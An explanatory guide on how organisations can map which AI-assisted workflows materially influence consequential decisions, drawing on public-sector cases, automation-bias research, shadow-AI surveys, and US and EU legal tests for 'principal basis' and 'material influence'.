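# How an organisation can map which of its AI-assisted workflows are consequential

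## What makes a workflow consequential

A workflow is consequential if an AI system's output materially influences a decision and errors in that decision would do substantial harm to the organisation, the people it serves, or both. Organisations look for these workflows because they cannot check everything with equal care. A large employer may use AI in email, case files, phone lines and hiring, and most of that use is harmless. A few uses can cause someone to lose their income, and it is often hard to tell from the outside which.

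Some public benefits offices use AI in consequential workflows. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), some US states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Florida's lawmakers have included an AI check of food-assistance eligibility in their 2027 budget. Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to review food-assistance payments before they go out. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the department's chief operating officer told state senators that it had completed 17,500 of these reviews in three months, far more than a person or a team could manage in a year. At that rate, a fault in the tool would quickly affect many payments.

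### Why a list of AI tools does not answer the question

Most organisations start with an inventory of the AI products they have bought, with the supplier and number of users for each. They need one, but it only describes the software, and the danger lies in what people do with it. A chatbot that takes up one row in the inventory can draft both a lunch invitation and the reasons for refusing a disability benefit.

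A case from the Australian state of Victoria shows how little one can learn from such a row. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), examined how a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The report listed a doll that was part of the concerns about the father as a strength of the parents' care, under the heading of "age-appropriate toys". OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) also reports, from the department's figures, that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. That figure counts everyone who visited the site, whatever they used it for. The department found 100 cases with signs that ChatGPT might have helped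 to write the documents only after it reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit. OVIC concluded that even after issuing guidance on generative AI, the department had "almost no visibility" of how staff were using the tools.

In this case the flaws in the report changed neither the department's decision nor the court's, because a legal officer noticed them. A list of tools would not have shown the department that this outcome depended on one attentive reader.

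How an AI product is used matters as much as which product it is. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses three modes. In automation, the system completes the task, including the decision. In augmentation, the system supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides. In collaboration, the person and the system go back and forth until a decision emerges. An organisation can use one language model in all three modes, so the useful unit of study is the workflow.

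### The terms

A workflow is the steps, people and systems that, in sequence, turn an input into a result. For example, an application for housing support arrives, a clerk scans it, a caseworker checks income and rent and makes a decision, and a letter goes out. An AI output is anything an AI system contributes to a workflow, such as a score, summary, draft, recommendation or action the system takes itself.

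A decision point is the step at which an outcome becomes fixed or an option closes off. Signing a refusal is an obvious one, but sorting steps are easier to miss. Canada's immigration department uses automated tools to sort hundreds of thousands of visa applications a year before an officer opens the file. It maintains that these tools never refuse anyone and that officers control every final decision. But New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites a lawyer for applicants who says they have no formal way to challenge the sorting itself. If nobody reviews the sorting, it has settled at least how much attention the file will get.

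Material influence means the AI output changes the substance of a decision, so some outcomes would be different without it. A tool that corrects the spelling in a refusal letter has no material influence on the refusal. A summary that leaves out half of an applicant's rent may turn an approval into a refusal, even though a person signs it. Some laws set their own threshold for influence.

A formal statement that "a human decided" does not settle the matter. In February 2026 Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, received a refusal of her application for permanent residence in Canada, as Powell (2026) recounts in a column for the Jamaica Gleaner. The Toronto Star investigated, and haroldbasset, in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, summarises its story on the forum Slashdot. The department's AI assistant had made up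 job duties for her, among them wiring and assembling control circuits, and the department refused her because her duties did not match. It attached a disclaimer: an officer had verified all generated content, and generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. Perhaps both statements are true in the sense the department intended. On the reported facts the invented duties were still the ground for the refusal, and that is material influence. (The public account rests mostly on the refusal letter and on the applicant's lawyer, who does not know what the officer saw on the screen.)

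Reliance is the extent to which people act on AI output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A caseworker who says in a survey that she distrusts a tool but then accepts all forty of its recommendations relies on it heavily. Over-reliance means following the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can be calculated with formulas, but only after somebody has established which outputs were right.

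Escalation means passing a case or concern to someone with more authority, expertise or time. A caseworker who finds two conflicting income records and sends the file to a senior colleague has escalated it. If she instead accepts the AI summary, which mentions only one of the records, she has missed an escalation, and nobody with authority sees the conflict.

Institutional harm is damage to the organisation and to those it serves through wrong decisions, lost money, legal liability, lost service, lost skill or lost public trust. These harms tend to occur together. Between 2013 and 2015 an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency sent tens of thousands of residents fraud notices demanding repayment, fines and 400% interest. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, and in 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement over 3,000 false accusations, Michigan Public reports. Lost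 skill is harder to see. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home-care hours, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. De Liban was the state's opponent in court, but if his account is right, Arkansas could have corrected a wrong result in that time only by chance.

### Automation bias

Many organisations respond to worries about AI by placing a person between the output and the decision. This can fail mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The term comes from research on aviation and healthcare, where people worked with automated aids long before language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error.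 In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong suggestion. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software alerts that produced both. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. Because people benefit from following correct suggestions, telling staff to be sceptical is a crude remedy.

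Experience and training do not reliably protect people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. On images with a wrong suggestion, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and the setting artificial, so these percentages should not be applied to a working hospital, still less to a benefits office. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that recruited doctors in Pakistan in the summer of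 2025, found an effect in the same direction. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but those whose version contained deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse, NEJM Clinician reports.

Time pressure probably makes this worse, since it leaves officers little time to disagree with the computer. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer cited by New Canadian Media, points to internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application. She argues that a high-risk flag leads them to look for reasons to refuse. She represents people whom the department has refused, and no independent review has tested her claim against the newer triage system.

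### Why one question is not enough

Whether a workflow is consequential depends on four things: whether the AI output changes the decision, how far staff rely on it, whether cases that look wrong reach somebody who can deal with them, and how bad an error would be. Using whichever of these is easiest to measure as a proxy for the rest is usually misleading.

In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, an AI tool proposes doses and a pharmacist recalculates every one. The tool has a strong influence, since she sometimes adopts a dose she would not have chosen alone, but she catches most errors. Protecting her time to check doses matters more than fixing the workflow. If a manager doubled her caseload, the tool would become dangerous even though its accuracy had not changed, and an inventory of tools would not show the difference.

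In an office where everyone accepts the AI's suggested subject lines for internal emails, reliance is close to total, but an error causes only a moment's confusion. A team that measured reliance alone would rank this workflow among its most consequential.

In the third case, a council has a written procedure for doubtful AI output, a named senior officer and a dedicated mailbox, but the mailbox has received nothing in six months. The tool may have made no doubtful suggestions. Staff may also have missed them, had no time to report them, or been discouraged by seeing a colleague get a cold reply. The empty mailbox doesn't show which explanation is right, so people can be misled by a workflow that looks like the council's safest on paper.

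Harm alone is not enough to rank by either. Almost any wrong decision in a benefits office hurts someone, so nearly every decision would rank at the top, including those made without AI.

### An invented benefits office

Consider an invented benefits office that receives 120,000 applications a year, about 10,000 a month, and uses five AI tools.

| Tool in the invented office | What it produces | Who acts on it |
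|---|---|---|
| Recommender | A summary of each case and a proposal to approve or refuse | The caseworker who decides the application |
| Fraud scorer | A score that picks cases for investigation | Fraud investigators |
| Letter drafter | Drafts of letters to applicants | The caseworker who sends the letter, and the applicant who reads it |
| Public chatbot | Answers to questions from the public | People working out whether and how to apply |
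| Meeting-note taker | Notes of internal meetings | Staff who attended, and staff who did not |

The office is made up, but its tools are ordinary. Canada's immigration department has confirmed that it uses AI and analytics to triage applications, generate summaries for officers and run chatbots for clients, as Alota reports in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model similar to the fraud scorer, which helps to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should review. The department stresses that its staff make every decision on the selected cases. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness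 Lab reply that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so many people go through an intrusive check for nothing. Both positions appear in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The department means the decision about the money, but being selected for review already affects the claimant.

Readers may find it useful to rank the five tools in the invented office by importance now, using only the table, and to keep the ranking. Managers in a real organisation can do the same before the work begins, because the difference between their first guess and the final map is a fair measure of how much they knew about their own workflows. The table leaves out a good deal, including how long a caseworker spends on each file, what happens to claims with a low fraud score, and what staff later do with the notes.

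### The order of the work, and who does it

The organisation first lists the decisions that AI output feeds. For each decision, it then tests whether the output changes the outcome, measures how far staff rely on it, traces who escalates what to whom, and estimates the harm of an error. The ranking comes last. This order saves effort, since there is little point in measuring reliance on an output that feeds no decision. But it need not be rigid. If an early interview reveals a step where a wrong output could cause a family to lose its home, it would be foolish to delay examining that step.

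Process owners, the managers responsible for a workflow from end to end, usually draw up the list. They know the official procedure and have the authority to open the files. They also have an interest in a reassuring result, so someone else should rate their workflows too.

Frontline workers know what actually happens, including which fields everyone skips, which summaries nobody trusts and which chatbots are open in another browser tab. An hour beside a caseworker will often reveal more than a week with the procedure manual. Irons and colleagues likewise begin with the workflow and the experts who carry it out, because they aim to understand how people do the work in practice.

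Risk staff keep the ratings comparable between departments and hold the results in one place. The British Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly counts experts in the business area and the colleagues who use the tools among the participants, and it encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks. Auditors later redo the tests on a sample of workflows to see whether they get the same answers. In a small organisation one person may have to be both process owner and risk officer, but the auditor should be somebody who did not draw the map.

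## Listing the decisions that AI output feeds

The process owners' list needs one row for each decision that AI output feeds. One tool may appear in several rows, and some rows will involve no tool from the inventory. An organisation can build the list by starting from its decisions or from its tools. Each method misses things the other finds, so most organisations should use both.

The process owner starts by listing the decisions the organisation makes about people and money. In the invented benefits office, these include approving or refusing an application, opening a fraud investigation and recovering an overpayment. For each decision, she asks what information the decision-maker had and where it came from. A caseworker might then mention that she translates foreign bank letters with a free chatbot on her phone, which a register of licences would not show. The list can be incomplete because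 people include only what they think of as decisions, and few would include the order in which files reach their desk.

Somebody can start from the tools, taking the organisation's licences, accounts and logs and following each output until it reaches a person who acts on it. In the invented office, the harmless-looking meeting-note taker records a weekly meeting about difficult cases. Its notes go into the case files, where another caseworker reads them months later as the record of what colleagues agreed. This search misses the phone chatbot and any AI inside a service that the office bought under another name.

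Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many decisions both searches missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the invented office finds 12 AI-fed decisions by starting from decisions and 15 by starting from tools, with 9 on both lists. The decision search found 9 of the 15 on the tool list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all AI-fed decisions, the total is 12 / 0.6, or 20. The two lists together hold 18, so about two are missing. The estimate is crude with numbers this small, and it assumes that the two searches miss things independently. In practice both will tend to miss a chatbot on a personal phone, so the true gap is probably larger.

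### Documents and purchase records

Procedure manuals, forms and lists of who may sign what are the easiest place to begin, because they identify the official decision points and the people responsible. But they describe the work as it was designed, often before the organisation used any AI. It helps to mark every step where a person reads, sorts or writes something, since AI can be introduced at any of these steps without a change to the manual.

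Purchase records reveal AI that nobody in the organisation operates. In *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list of AI uses omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told the auditors they had not known that ID.me used AI in its services. The list also omitted several contracted tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases.

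Searching contracts for words like "AI" may miss some tools because, as the agency's procurement officials pointed out, contracts usually describe the result the buyer wants and may not mention the technology. An official who had tried such searches still thought them feasible. Asking suppliers directly is probably more reliable, and the organisation should ask again after major updates. An office can also acquire an AI tool without buying anything, because AI features inside ordinary business software are often active by default, according to a warning from the security company Zscaler that Rowe reports in *Risks of 'Shadow AI'*.

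### Interviews, shadowing and logs

Interviews are necessary but unreliable for finding small, habitual uses of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would like to do a task with what they did. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did. The difference between stated preference and behaviour was significant for 8 of 12 easy tasks but only 3 of 12 difficult ones. These were experimental tasks, some of them trivial, but a caseworker who asks for a summary out of habit may also forget doing so. Asking "could you open the last file you closed and take me through it?" is better than asking "do you use AI?" Observing people as they work also catches uses they forget to mention, although some will be more careful when watched.

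Usage logs usually record an account, an application and a time, so they help to find teams that nobody thought to interview but are much less useful for tracing where the output went. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) classifies nearly half of the chats with its Copilot assistant as support for analysis, decisions and problem-solving. Chat assistants therefore deserve a close look, but a manager still has to ask which decisions the chats supported. Logs of how often staff override a tool are used later, when the organisation measures reliance. It is also wise to read the logs by team. Young (2026) argues in *Adoption Telemetry*, a paper on measuring AI use from system records, that scoring individuals would turn the exercise into surveillance and damage the trust on which honest data depends.

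Process mining uses time-stamped system records to reconstruct how work flows. The analyst needs at least a case number, the name of each event and the time it happened. Software puts each case's events in order and counts the different routes. In the invented office, the manual might list four steps: an application arrives, the recommender produces its summary, a caseworker opens the documents and the caseworker decides. The records for one month's 10,000 applications might show 7,000 that took this route and 2,600 in which nobody opened the documents. In the other 400, an automated account changed the case status overnight, a step that no manual describes and no interviewee mentioned. The method only works on systems that record events, so it would miss text that a caseworker copied from a browser window.

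### Unapproved use

The organisation mostly has to ask staff which AI tools they use without permission, often called shadow AI. Current survey estimates of the share of workers who use such tools range from a fifth to more than four-fifths, largely because the survey questions differ.

| Survey reported by | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026) | Workers who use AI outside the IT department's control (Lenovo) | One-fifth to one-third |
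| Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* | Workers who use unapproved tools every month | Half |
| PagerDuty (2026) | Office staff who have ever used AI at work while believing that policy forbade it | 66% |
| TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* | Workers who use unsanctioned AI (UpGuard) | Over 80% |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell technology to employers, and some of those companies sell protection against the problem they measure. Lenovo's sample is one of the better described. It covered 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. None of these figures can replace an organisation's own survey.

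Public bodies have the same problem. KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools, while only 22% of public sector organisations had adopted AI. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which Google sponsored, found that 70% of enthusiastic users in offices that provide poor tools use AI without their manager knowing.

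Managers should fill in the survey too, since the person who commissions the map may be one of the heaviest users of unapproved AI. *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the software company TrustedTech found unapproved use among 65% of decision-makers and 31% of the staff below them. About 14% of employees did not know whether their employer had approved the tools they used, so the survey needs a "don't know" option for that question.

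The form also needs an option for people who know the AI policy but don't follow it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, used a form that offered "Yes, and follows it" but had no accurate answer for such people. Asking which tasks people use the tools for is also more useful than asking whether they use them. When Microsoft asked British workers about unapproved assistants, 49% reported using them for workplace messages, 40% for reports and presentations and 22% for finance tasks. A benefits office would want to follow up the finance answers first.

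Even a well-designed form will miss some AI use, because people are embarrassed or afraid to report it. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Ling, Kale and Imas, asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and that of their peers. The reported rate for their own use was about 30 percentage points lower. As KQED notes, the students may have hidden their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both.

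A list experiment avoids some of this. Suppose 400 people in the invented office take part. Half receive four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home this month", and report only how many are true. The other half receive the same four plus "I have used an AI tool for work that the office has not approved". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of staff have used such a tool, and no one has had to admit it individually. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this technique with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed AI-assisted cheating when asked directly.

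The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. If the typical answer varies by one statement either way, the margin of error in the invented office is about 20 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. That is enough to tell a director that the problem exists, but not which team has it. Researchers can reduce the noise by giving everyone two lists and putting the sensitive statement in one of them, so that every answer contributes to the estimate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 1,996 people and asked another 504 directly for comparison. Few organisations can survey that many staff. Most will do better with a plain anonymous form and a credible promise that nobody will face discipline for an honest answer.

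### Outputs that sit upstream

AI outputs are easiest to overlook when they enter the work several steps before a decision, because they look like ordinary documents by the time they reach the person with authority to make it.

Summaries are the most common kind of AI output that feeds decisions. A caseworker who receives one from a colleague may not know that software wrote it and cannot see what it left out. A triage score determines who gets attention and when, as does the sorting of Canadian visa applications.

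AI-drafted selection criteria are harder to spot. Suppose a manager in the invented office asks a chatbot to draft the criteria for a caseworker post, and it includes two years' experience with a particular case-management system. A panel then scores 80 applicants by hand. Its members would sincerely say they hadn't used AI to choose between candidates. But the chatbot's requirement affected every score, and an experienced caseworker from a neighbouring authority that uses different software never reaches an interview.

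An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in other software, can also change a record that someone later relies on. According to TechRadar's article, an opinion piece by an employee of a risk company, such agents run with the user's own permissions. In many systems an auditor will therefore see the change under the employee's name and take it for her work. Rowe also reports a survey of 2,000 British and American workers for the security company BlackFog, in which about half admitted connecting AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval.

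An investigator can find these outputs by working backwards. For each document, score or record that the decision-maker used, she asks who or what produced it and from what, and repeats the question until she reaches something from outside the organisation, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. This takes perhaps an hour for a complicated file, so it is sensible to do it for only a handful of finished cases in each workflow.

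### The US federal inventory

The largest public attempt at a list of this kind is the US government's annual inventory of AI uses. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is 69% more than the 2,133 in the previous edition, a figure reported in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Government Executive reports growth of 105% because it starts from a 2024 figure of 1,757.

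Part of the growth in entries came from agencies changing what they reported. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman says that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to include research and development projects. Roughly 9% of all entries describe uses that agencies have already retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

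The inventory also omits the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which do not report, and most basic and applied research, which is exempt. More important for anyone copying the format, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets agencies report twenty common uses once each, however many offices use them. These include sorting incoming email, writing first drafts and summarising long reports, whose outputs can decide a case at a later step. Agencies must still list such a use separately if they class it as "high-impact", a label that depends on how far the output determines a decision. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* gives only estimated licence counts for its common uses.

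Even a complete inventory would be hard to count, because people disagree about what one use is. The tax agency had one entry for a model that first selected tax returns for research audits and later for enforcement audits in two other units. GAO thought these should be separate entries, but the agency disagreed because the goal was similar. For a map of decisions, GAO is right, because each unit audits different taxpayers and a mistake would have different consequences. Brookings found agencies doing the opposite, listing the same tool several times for different offices. Some also counted statistical programming languages as AI uses.

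A board learns little from hearing that the organisation has "mapped 140 uses, up from 90". It would learn more if the director took twenty finished cases at random, traced each one back to find the AI outputs that fed into it, and reported how many of those outputs were missing from the list.

### Why active users are a poor guide

The number of active users on a usage dashboard also doesn't show which decisions AI output feeds. Microsoft's dashboard counts someone as an active Copilot user after one intentional action in 28 days, as Young explains. An employee who asked for one synonym in that period counts the same as one who drafts every refusal letter with the tool.

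Young cites figures from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, to show how wide the difference can be. The company's own account, *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (Altemus, 2026), covers 163,638 employees. Of those who used AI, 57% spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. A later ActivTrak release, *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026), covers 120,620 workers. More than 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only 2% of the workforce had AI consistently built into their work. Young gives the 2% as a share of AI users, but that share would be nearer 5% based on ActivTrak's published stages. ActivTrak's clients chose to monitor their staff, so they may not be typical, and the company sells a product that measures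 depth of use.

Depth of use, measured in hours, is also a poor guide for this purpose. A caseworker in the invented office who spends fifteen seconds reading the recommender's proposal on each of fifteen files spends less than four minutes a day with AI. ActivTrak would place her in its lightest group, although the tool fed into every decision she made. A colleague who spends two hours polishing a newsletter with a chatbot would look like the heavy user. The list therefore needs a count of decisions, which neither dashboard contains.

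### What goes into one entry

Agencies use the federal form to describe the problem, the expected benefits and the system's outputs. The form has no field for the decision that the output feeds, who receives the output or how many cases it covers. Some answers are also too vague to use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found one FBI tool whose output is described only as "text".

Six fields are enough to begin with. This is how the invented office might fill them in for its fraud scorer.

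| Field | Entry for the invented fraud scorer | Where the office found it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which applications to investigate for fraud | Procedure manual |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 for each application, without reasons | Shadowing an investigator |
| Who receives it | The investigation team, whose queue holds only the highest scores | Interviews and system settings |
| Volume | 10,000 scores a month, of which the top 500 go to investigators | System logs |
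| Who is affected | The 500 applicants under investigation, their households, and anyone whose fraud or error the scorer misses | Case files |
| What follows | The application waits for weeks while an investigator requests documents, and the office refuses applicants who do not reply in time. The other 9,500 applications get no fraud check. | Process mining and a sample of letters |

If the office doesn't know what to put in a field, it should write "not known" and name someone who will find out. Staff at the US tax agency accepted partial entries in 2025 because they preferred them to none. That was reasonable at the start, but cuts had also led the agency to suspend its quality reviews, and GAO found 62 entries with at least one defect.

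The "What follows" column usually takes the longest to fill in, and doing so often reveals that another row is needed. In the invented office, the sample of files shows that the fraud score also appears at the top of the caseworker's screen, next to the recommender's proposal. Nobody had intended caseworkers to use it. The office must now add a row for the decision to approve or refuse, and list the fraud score among the outputs that feed it.

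## Deciding whether the output materially influences the outcome

For each workflow on the list, the organisation now has to decide whether some outcomes would be different without the AI output. Lawmakers face the same question when they attach duties to only some uses of AI, and their tests give different results even for quite ordinary tools. An organisation has to know which test binds it, but that is not enough for a map, because a tool can fall outside every legal definition and still change who gets a benefit. A more direct method is to have staff decide the same cases with and without the output and count the decisions that differ.

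The invented benefits office has no country, so its managers can try their five tools under each law in turn.

### The US federal test

Under a 2025 OMB memorandum, US agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six listed interests. These include civil rights, human health, and access to jobs, housing and government services.

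*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, gives the most detailed guidance on "principal basis". It sets out three steps. An agency first checks whether the use belongs to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as screening job applicants. It then asks whether the output is in fact a principal basis for the decision. Last, it looks at other rules and conditions, such as whether the official can still open the documents behind an AI summary. An agency can rebut the presumption only with documented facts, and it must notify its chief AI officer. The memo covers only federal hiring, so it applies to a benefits office only by analogy.

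Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", so the agency has to find out what actually justified the decision, whoever signed it. For example, when a tool summarises a job application against the requirements, the summary is generally not a principal basis if the official reads the application and decides from that. If officials in practice approve the summary without looking at the record behind it, the summary is a principal basis, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The same applies when an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the tool's reasons. A score that nobody can trace to the agreed criteria and the applicant's own answers is likely to be a principal basis even if a person certifies it.

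Under Kupor's rule, the recommender in the invented office is the principal basis for the decision in the 2,600 applications a month where, according to the system records, nobody opened the documents. It probably is not for most of the rest, provided that the caseworkers' reasons come from the documents. An assessment based on the procedure manual, which describes every caseworker opening the documents, would have been wrong.

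Kupor also expects that the official "would reach the same result on review of the source documents". An organisation can test this by experiment. The memo asks agencies to sample a tool's output for accuracy, but a tool can be accurate on nearly every file and still change the decision on borderline ones.

### The dispute over "principal basis"

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 federal AI inventory, according to FedScoop, compared with roughly 16% under the older labels a year before. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell into categories presumed to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory at Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies did this because the output was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she finds "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White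 House, thinks people often cannot tell whether an output is a principal basis. She finds it much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

OPM makes the opposite complaint. Kupor argues that agencies may be harming federal hiring by failing to use AI while under orders to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. His chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. He welcomes the memo's clear instructions but objects to its treatment of tools that assess and summarise job applicants and make recommendations about them. He argues that such a tool can strongly influence who gets the job and still not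 be covered by the safeguards.

The inventory figures are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem. Twelve per cent of the 2025 entries is about 430 uses, and 16% of the 2024 entries is about 340, so the number of uses under safeguards rose while the share fell. Part of that fall comes from NASA's new research entries, because only one of NASA's 425 entries is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%. The phrase "principal basis" is not new either. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that the Biden administration already used it to define AI that affects people's rights. FedScoop's finding that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline for complying with the safeguards, and that some removed the high-impact label, supports the critics better. Those agencies may have reviewed their uses more carefully and been right to make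 the changes, but they also had a strong incentive to make them.

Both sides agree that the label does not forbid a tool. It requires the agency to test the tool, assess its impact and monitor it, so they disagree about whether that work is worth doing for a tool that a person is supposed to check. I think Friedler's question is too broad for a legal threshold, because it would include the search box that finds a file, but it is a good first filter for mapping because it is quick and errs on the side of inclusion. In the invented office, it would keep the recommender, the fraud scorer, the meeting notes in case files and the chatbot that a caseworker uses to translate bank letters. The office could then test those for actual influence.

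### The EU test

The EU's AI Act classes certain systems in listed sensitive areas as high-risk by default, including those that a public authority intends to use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble describes such a system as one that has no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for each.

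| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or scoring them |
| Improving the result of a finished human activity | Clarifying the wording of a completed evaluation | Replacing a finished plan with a substantially different one |
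| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing a reviewer which past eligibility checks depart from the usual pattern | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that may apply | Recommending an outcome in the case |

None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, such as their reliability or economic situation. The Commission also wants all four to be read narrowly. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many suppliers expect.

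The European approach differs from Kupor's on this point. In the United States, an official's genuine review of the record can take a tool out of the high-impact category. In the European Commission's reading, human involvement does not affect whether a system belongs on the list, so a supplier cannot take a system off it by requiring a person to check the output. The person's role counts only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

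Several of the draft's examples would fit the invented office. A system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is one that ranks applications for income support when the office has limited capacity, because the ranking affects whether and when people get the money. A tool that flags applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a person then takes over, since the flag exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay and possible refusal.

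Linked systems count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. In that case, a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. The Commission wants to stop suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. If the invented office has configured its fraud scorer and recommender to work together, it would have to assess them together.

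The draft is more lenient about summaries and translations. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a handler deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. It also exempts translating benefit applications, on the ground that translation is unavoidable but not decisive for eligibility. The second exemption is hard to accept, because a tool that turns a weekly rent into a monthly one may well decide the case, and a caseworker who cannot read the original cannot catch the mistake.

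The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as the supplier describes it in instructions, contracts and marketing, but a map has to record what staff do with it. The European Commission partly closes this gap by counting high-risk uses as intended if a supplier presents a general-purpose tool as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, adds that an organisation that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose can itself take on the supplier's obligations. An office that encouraged caseworkers to ask a general chatbot who qualifies for a benefit would run that risk.

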